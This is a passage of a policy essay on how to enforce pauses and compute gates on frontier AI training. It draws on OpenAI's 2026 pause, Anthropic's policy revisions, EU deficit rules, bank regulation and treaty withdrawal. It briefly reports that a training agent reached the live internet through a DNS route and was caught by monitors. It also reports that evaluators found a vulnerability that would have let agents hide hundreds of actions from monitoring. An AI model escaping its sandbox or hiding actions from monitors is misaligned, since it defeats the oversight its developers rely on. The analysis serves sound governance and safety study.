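Critics have called OpenAI's conditions for resuming work circular. To end a halt at the Critical level, OpenAI must have safeguards that meet its own standard, and the critics say it has never published what that standard requires. If so, OpenAI could follow its procedure exactly without outsiders learning whether the safeguards were good enough.

This criticism applies only partly to the September conditions. Anyone with access to the system could check whether the DNS gap was closed. The red-teaming condition is much weaker, because it required OpenAI to carry out the tests but did not specify any result that would have kept training stopped. The tests found serious problems, yet the condition was met as soon as they were done.

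OpenAI later published a standard of sorts. In the October post, which The Tribune quotes, it said its tests had found no way for agents to get online that was both easy to use and hidden from its monitors. This standard allows routes that are hard to use or that the monitors would notice. That may be an acceptable risk, especially since the monitors caught the September agent. But outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI chose the standard before or after it saw the results.

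OpenAI has a reasonable case for keeping some discretion. A fixed list of requirements written in July might well have missed the DNS route, and the company's own agents found flaws that nobody had known about. No law required it to stop, but it accepted what it called "great cost and delays" to its research and restarted under tighter restrictions than before. OpenAI also argues that some faults appear only in use. Earlier in the summer, it restored limited access to another internal model in stages, which it said let it find and fix gaps before giving more staff access, as IT Brief New Zealand reports. Before restoring that access, it tested its new monitoring by replaying earlier cases of misbehaviour. The monitoring caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged what it missed to be minor. This test is useful, but it covers only the cases that prompted the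 new monitoring.

These are good arguments for flexible standards, and Alaga and Schuett also expect the decision to need discretion, but the arguments don't show that the developer should exercise that discretion. OpenAI judged in August that it was safe to resume reinforcement learning, and within about a month an agent had found another way out. The September incident was minor and the monitors caught it, so it doesn't prove that the August decision was wrong, but it does suggest that someone other than the developer should also check whether the developer's repairs are adequate.

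Outside evaluators examined OpenAI's monitoring in 2026, but too early to answer this question. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. They published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training had resumed, but they had assessed the system as it stood on and before 21 July. OpenAI told them that it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports.

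The review therefore doesn't show whether the system was safe on 1 October. The evaluators had unusually deep access, but their 61-page report stayed inside OpenAI. OpenAI could redact the public summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it removed. An evaluator in this position can help a developer find faults, but cannot judge a second attempt without the power to check the repairs and publish a verdict.

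### Safety cases as a condition for resuming

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's September incident report mentions a safety case for a training run that relied on two assumptions: the model could not reach the live internet, and monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The incident showed that the model could reach the live internet. Monitoring largely worked as assumed, but detection was of limited use without a quick stop.

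OpenAI paused because part of this argument had failed, so a retry rule could require the developer to submit a revised safety case before resuming. The revised case would identify the broken assumption, explain why it had seemed sound, and give evidence for its replacement. The judge would then have specific claims to check. For September, these might include that no training system can reach the internet, that the monitors catch a set share of simulated escapes, and that an unresolved alert stops a run within thirty minutes.

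The case should also list the observations that would disprove it. If a model later reached the internet, for example, the pause would return automatically, without a debate over whether the incident was severe enough.

Suppose the first safety case for the failed model in the example assumed that filters would stop a novice from getting help with a pathogen, and testers got past them. The second case might rely on new filters, restricted access, or further training that removed the model's ability to give that help. Each option needs different evidence, so evaluators can also use the safety case to choose the new tests.

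A serious weakness of safety cases is that the developer writes them and chooses which dangers to discuss. OpenAI's two assumptions looked sensible until an agent found the DNS route, and a reviewer who read only the safety case might have approved it. The judge therefore needs people whose job is to attack the argument, with enough access to try routes the developer has not considered.

Such a check takes time. The METR and Redwood exercise lasted three weeks, and if evaluators had begun a check of that length on 20 September, they would have finished on 11 October, ten days after OpenAI resumed training.

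## Why a failed gate may go unenforced, and which rules prevent it

A developer has little reason to work through a retry procedure if it can get the failure waived. Governments that agreed to a strict rule before anyone had failed may well grant the waiver, because the rule's drawbacks look much larger once they have to apply it. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott explained it in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) with the example of a flood plain. A government that wants nobody to live there can announce that it will never build flood defences. But if people build houses there anyway, the government will prefer to protect them, and people build because they expect this.

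The same can happen with a gate. Suppose a developer can spend $0.5 billion on safety work that cuts its chance of failing from 50% to 20%. A hold after a failure costs the country $5 billion, most of it borne by the developer, while a waiver causes expected harm of $4 billion. If the developer knows the government will enforce the hold, it does the safety work, and the expected cost to the country is 0.5 + 0.2 × 5 = $1.5 billion. If it expects a waiver, it skips the work, and the expected cost is 0.5 × 4 = $2 billion. Enforcement is therefore the better policy, but after a failure the hold costs $5 billion and the waiver $4 billion, so a government that decides case by case will grant the waiver.

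In practice the pressure to waive the hold is probably stronger than this, because lost revenue is visible within months, while the harm is an estimate that people can dispute. A government would probably enforce the hold if testers found something frightening, but ambiguous failures are the most likely to go unenforced.

### Who gains from a waiver

The developer gains most directly from leaving a failed gate unenforced. OpenAI writes in *People must remain in control of the future* that its September pause had "a real competitive cost", and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Developers may overestimate how much a delay hurts them, though. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Anthropic's shares rose about 9% on the day it announced that it had postponed training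 its next model. Investors evidently don't treat every delay as a disaster, although one day's trading proves little and Anthropic had chosen that delay itself.

The developer's government gains from leaving a failed gate unenforced if it regards the company as an asset in a contest with another country. Trump has cited the risk of China catching up as an argument for lighter rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A government that believes this is unlikely to enforce a year-long hold on its own developers while Chinese developers continue training.

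Its willingness to enforce can also change with an election. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and that their leaders want AI legislation the White House may resist. The officials who have to apply a fallback rule may have opposed it from the start.

Evaluators whom the developer hires and pays also gain from leniency. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues measured this effect in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013), an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked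 some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then polluted less. Rechecking would be harder to copy for a gate than random assignment and central payment, because a model's honesty is harder to remeasure than smoke.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) only partly addresses the problem. It rules out external reviewers whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, so a firm that earned 90% of its income from AI developers would not be excluded. Anthropic also chooses the reviewers, subject to approval by its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that appoints some of the company's directors.

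### When hiding a failure pays

A developer that discovers a failure before anyone else may not need a waiver, because it can hide the failure. Reporting it would cost the developer D, mainly in revenue lost during the hold. If the developer hides it, someone finds out with probability p, and the developer then bears D plus a penalty S for concealment, so hiding costs p(D + S) on average. Reporting costs no more than hiding only if S is at least D(1 − p)/p. If D is $2 billion and p is 0.2, the penalty must be at least $8 billion.

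| Chance of discovery | Penalty needed if reporting costs $0.5 billion | If it costs $2 billion | If it costs $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $9.5 billion | $38 billion | $190 billion |
| 20% | $2 billion | $8 billion | $40 billion |
| 50% | $0.5 billion | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 80% | $0.13 billion | $0.5 billion | $2.5 billion |

A harsher fallback rule raises D. If a step back costs the developer $10 billion instead of the $2 billion a hold would have cost, the necessary penalty rises from $8 billion to $40 billion, unless inspectors also get better at finding concealed failures. Few companies could pay $40 billion, and a government might be reluctant to bankrupt one that couldn't. Existing penalties are far smaller. A fine of 3% of worldwide turnover, as in the EU's AI Act, comes to $1.5 billion for a company with sales of $50 billion. With D at $2 billion and S at $1.5 billion,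 the fine is enough only if the chance of discovery is at least D/(D + S), or 57%. The threat of prison might make executives more careful than this calculation implies.

Employees are probably the best means of raising p, because many of them would know about a failure. Anthropic's policy requires the company to share its unredacted Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models, with at least 200 employees. If 200 people know of a failure and each has an independent 0.1% chance of reporting it, p is 18%. If each has a 1% chance, p is 87%, and the penalty needed for a $2 billion hold falls from about $9 billion to $0.3 billion. Colleagues influence one another, so their decisions won't be independent, but making people feel slightly safer about speaking up could still matter more than greatly increasing the penalty.

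The draft by Scher and colleagues tries to bring about such a change. It voids confidentiality agreements that would limit protected disclosures, forbids retaliation against whistleblowers and their families, and has the parties offer them asylum. They mention cash rewards as an option, but note that a state might seem to be paying foreigners to betray their country. Anthropic's own policy allows anonymous reporting and protects those who report. But in July the company narrowed the group entitled to the fully unredacted reports, which had included all staff with regular clearance, saying that some of the information is highly sensitive. Secrecy and oversight conflict here, because every additional reader makes both a leak of secrets and the exposure of a concealed failure more likely.

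Graduated responses reduce what a developer loses by reporting a failure. Suppose a developer that reports promptly faces restrictions costing $0.5 billion, while one whose failure others discover faces the full $2 billion hold plus S. With p at 0.2, reporting has no higher expected cost than concealment if 0.5 is no more than 0.2 × (2 + S), so S need only be $0.5 billion instead of $8 billion. Similarly, the first member of a cartel to confess to the US Justice Department can escape prosecution. After the department made leniency more certain in 1993, applications rose from roughly one a year to one or more a month. However, cartel members have an incentive to confess before another member does, which a developer that alone knows about its failure lacks.

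Governments are also more likely to enforce a mild response. In the earlier example, the hold cost $5 billion and prevented $4 billion of harm. If a shorter hold combined with limits on use costs $2.5 billion and prevents $3 billion of that harm, the total cost is $3.5 billion, including the remaining $1 billion of harm. A waiver would cost $4 billion, so the government has a reason to enforce the rule even after the failure. But a developer might treat a mild response as a fee for continuing, so the response should become more severe after a repeated failure. Developers who are honest about a failure should also never be allowed weaker containment in return. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen needs the same security whether or not its developer admitted the failure.

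### How the EU's deficit rules gave way

The European Union's budget rules show how governments treat a fallback rule when large members break it. EU countries must keep their budget deficits below 3% of GDP. A country that exceeds the limit gets a deadline to correct its deficit, and a euro country can eventually be fined.

In November 2003, the European Commission proposed moving France and Germany a step closer to fines. The finance ministers did not reach the majority needed to adopt the proposals and agreed to put the procedure on hold. France and Germany could each vote on the other's case but not on their own. The European Court of Justice annulled the ministers' agreement in July 2004 but accepted that they could fail to adopt the Commission's proposals. By default nothing happened, which favoured the countries that had broken the rule.

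A 2011 reform reversed the voting rule on fines for euro countries. A fine the Commission proposed now took effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejected it within ten days, much as the Iran snapback restored sanctions unless the Security Council voted otherwise. The first serious test came in July 2016, when the ministers found that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action against their deficits. The fines could have reached 0.2% of GDP, or about €2 billion for Spain. But the regulation let the Commission recommend a smaller fine or none because of exceptional economic circumstances or at the country's reasoned request. After both countries made such requests, the Commission recommended fines of zero, and the ministers agreed.

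The reversed vote protected whatever the Commission proposed, so the decision to be lenient moved from the ministers to the Commission. The Commission had respectable reasons for leniency, since both countries had been through a severe recession and a fine would have enlarged the deficits it was meant to punish. Any fallback rule will eventually face a similar case. For a compute gate, a technical body whose finding takes effect automatically should therefore not also have the power to waive the consequences.

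The deficit limit had some effect even without fines. *Bunching at 3 Percent* (Caselli and Wingender, 2018) found that government deficits clustered around the limit, with fewer very large deficits, but also fewer surpluses, than would be expected without it. A developer might likewise aim to just pass the gate even if it doubted that anyone would enforce the consequences of failing.

### Bank rules that take effect by law

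American banking law leaves less to a vote. In the 1980s, supervisors let many insolvent savings and loan associations stay open in the hope that they would recover, and the clean-up cost taxpayers more than $100 billion. Each decision to wait may have seemed reasonable at the time, as Kydland and Prescott would have predicted. In 1991 Congress responded with prompt corrective action, which ties restrictions on a bank to its capital, the cushion that absorbs its losses.

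A bank whose capital falls below the required minimum must submit a plan to restore it, normally within 45 days, and faces limits on its growth and dividends. The restrictions become more severe as its capital shrinks. Once tangible equity falls to 2% of assets, supervisors have 90 days to put the bank into receivership or conservatorship, unless they document why another course would be better.

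Early studies of prompt corrective action were favourable. Aggarwal and Jacques, in *The Impact of FDICIA and Prompt Corrective Action on Bank Capital and Risk* (2001), found that banks raised their capital ratios after the law took effect without an offsetting increase in credit risk. After the 2008 financial crisis, however, the US Government Accountability Office concluded in *Bank Regulation* (2011) that the system had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund. Every bank that was subject to it for lack of capital and then failed had caused the fund a loss. The office recommended adding earlier indicators, because a bank can be in serious trouble before its reported capital shows it. Cole and White, in *When Time Is Not on Our Side* (2017), estimated that supervisors could have avoided more than a third of the cost of the failures by closing the banks sooner.

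A supervisor can quietly waive an automatic rule by changing the number that triggers it. In May 2008, IndyMac, a Californian savings bank, received $18 million from its parent company. Its supervisor let it count the money as if it had arrived by the end of March, which kept the bank in the highest capital category on paper. The bank collapsed in July.

A compute gate has the same weak point. Inspectors can count training operations fairly well, but whether a model passed depends on judgements about which version to test, how long to attack it and what counts as a harmful answer. When failure has automatic consequences, the pressure to avoid them shifts to those judgements. The rule should therefore settle them before the test and give more than one body access to the raw results.

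### How AI companies changed their own promises

Anthropic had a fallback rule until February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that the company had originally said its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped the unconditional promise.

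Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change. The first was that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear, partly because stronger models arrive before such studies finish. The second reason was a political climate hostile to regulation. The third was that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a RAND report that found that protecting model weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

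The current policy also argues that if a careful developer stops and the others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic now promises to delay in only two situations. In the first, it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses if the company no longer believes it has a significant lead, and a pause uses up that lead. Suppose Anthropic were seven months ahead, regarded three months as the smallest significant lead, and its rivals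 kept working at the same pace. The promise would lapse after four months, even if the fault had not been repaired. In the second situation, all close competitors can make strong safety arguments, and Anthropic promises to match them and to delay if it can't. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. A failed test on pathogens would trigger neither promise unless the model could also automate AI research.

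OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had a related clause since April 2025. If another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. OpenAI reasons that such a release raises the risk to the world whatever OpenAI does, so its own safeguards achieve less. To make the adjustment, it must confirm that the situation has changed, judge that the adjustment adds no meaningful risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions make the clause harder to abuse, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so the clause may have changed since.

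Critics saw Anthropic's change as a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that some observers now think no laboratory's safety commitments are worth relying on. People also disagree about what Anthropic had promised. In a LessWrong forum discussion titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant says Anthropic employees told them more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to stop. Another concedes that it was easy to get this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it.

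The competition argument is serious, and Anthropic may have been right that stopping alone would do little good. It also made the change before any model had forced a pause, which is more honest than waiving a rule during a failure. But the change is still a form of time inconsistency, because Anthropic withdrew the promise when it expected that it would not want to keep it. Two developers with clauses like these can also release each other from pausing, since each may continue if the other does.

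A developer can easily change such a policy. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, the board approves them after consulting the Trust, and the company may publish the new version on the day it takes effect. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Most of the changes look minor or sensible, but a developer that can amend its rule this quickly doesn't need a waiver to proceed after a failed gate.

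Amodei has since asked for rules that companies cannot withdraw. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wants legislation to slow it. According to InfoCom, the proposal would make it possible to block the training or use of a model whose capabilities exceed set limits and whose safeguards have not kept pace. Amodei also argues that one company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. Acting alone, Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait for new models, much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he proposes.

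### Leaving the agreement

A government that can't get a waiver may leave the agreement. Finke would let a state withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. He has in mind a country outside the agreement suddenly acquiring enough chips to match the leaders. The fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build, so signatories who learned of such a project would be free to respond by the time it was finished. The notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile among 86 international agreements in a study by Koremenos and Nau. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no capable country remained outside the agreement.

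Scher and colleagues require a state to give twelve months' notice before withdrawing. During that year, it must remove its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment from its territory, or make them permanently unusable, while the other members observe. After it leaves, they can still take Protective Actions against it, including sabotage and military strikes, if it works towards superintelligence.

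The difference is large on the example ladder. Under Finke's clause, a state whose developer had failed the gate to 9×10^26 FLOP could give notice, wait four months and then train the forbidden model on 50,000 H100s in 210 days. It would finish about eleven months after giving notice, so a hold of a year or more would achieve little. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the state would have no such chips left when the notice expired. But a state determined to leave might keep its chips and accept the consequences. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention hardware locks between the United States and China as one way to make leaving harder.

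North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993, suspended it one day before it would have taken effect, and claimed in 2003 that only one day of notice remained. An AI agreement should say that a party that suspends its withdrawal must give the full notice again if it resumes.

Other treaties have withdrawal rules worth adapting. Under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, as Finke describes it, a state whose notice period ends while it is party to an armed conflict remains bound until the conflict is over. A compute agreement could similarly keep a state bound while one of its developers had an unresolved failure. Otherwise the failure could prompt the state to withdraw. The Washington Naval Treaty required two years' notice, after which it ended for every member. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and all the limits lapsed two years later. Such a rule gives a state a reason to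 stay, because leaving would also free its rivals from their limits, but it lets one government end the ladder for everyone.

### Rules that make a waiver harder to get

No single rule blocks every route, because each leaves the developer or its government another one.

| Rule | What it prevents | How someone might still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic effect | Delay and deadlock among governments | By influencing the measurement that triggers it |
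| Published criteria | Quiet reinterpretation of a bad result | By arguing that the result is ambiguous |
| Outside judges | A developer clearing its own model | By choosing, paying or pressuring the judge |
| Time-limited waivers | An exception that quietly becomes permanent | By renewing it again and again |
| Costs that fall on rivals too | The claim that competitors will take the lead | By lobbying together for a waiver |

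Automatic effect seems the most valuable of these, since it changes what happens when governments do nothing. Amodei's proposal, as InfoCom describes it, would allow a model to be blocked, which is weaker than requiring it. Bank supervisors in the 1980s already had the power to close insolvent institutions. Automatic effect works best with published criteria that also define what an ambiguous result means. Anthropic reports that it applied the stricter safeguards in its own ambiguous cases, and a gate should require the same.

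Outside judges matter most when the developer is deciding whether to make an exception for itself. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks, the board and the Trust must also approve. This safeguard is useful because a developer would use that very argument to excuse a failure. External reviewers may publish their disagreement, but they can't block the decision. Anthropic asks for their comments within thirty days of sending them the report, so the comments may arrive after the decision. OpenAI's arrangement is looser. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model enters each new stage, and the company's own advisory group and a committee of its foundation's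 board "may" examine the outcome.

Some waivers will be justified. A stronger model might be the best defence against an attack already under way, or a country outside the agreement might be about to overtake everyone in it. If the scheme allowed no waivers, members could respond only by withdrawing, which is worse because it also ends inspections. The American nuclear regulator has a comparable instrument, the notice of enforcement discretion, which lets an operator miss a shutdown deadline for a short, stated period if it can show that continuing to run adds no net radiological risk.

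Waivers without an end date tend to last. In March 2020 the EU activated an escape clause that let governments depart from its budget rules during the pandemic, and it kept the clause active until the end of 2023. A waiver from a failed gate should therefore expire on a fixed date, and renewal should require both states' consent and new evidence. A time limit works for permission to use a model, because the developer can switch the model off again, but it works much less well for permission to train. In ninety days, 50,000 H100s can add almost 4×10^26 FLOP to a run, and nobody can take the resulting abilities back when the waiver expires. Permission to train should instead cap the compute and specify who keeps the weights afterwards. It also shouldn't count as a pass, because that would open the next step to a model that had failed the test.

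The hardest choice is whether to hold rival developers too. Holding every developer addresses the competition argument, but it also changes who will defend the rule. If one of five developers is held, the other four gain from its delay and have a reason to oppose a waiver, whereas if all five are held, the whole industry wants one. Between states, holding every developer helps enforcement, because a government will find it much easier to enforce a hold at home if its rival's developers are held too. Releasing each developer once its own model passes the test would also help, because those already released would have a commercial interest in keeping the failed developer to the rule.
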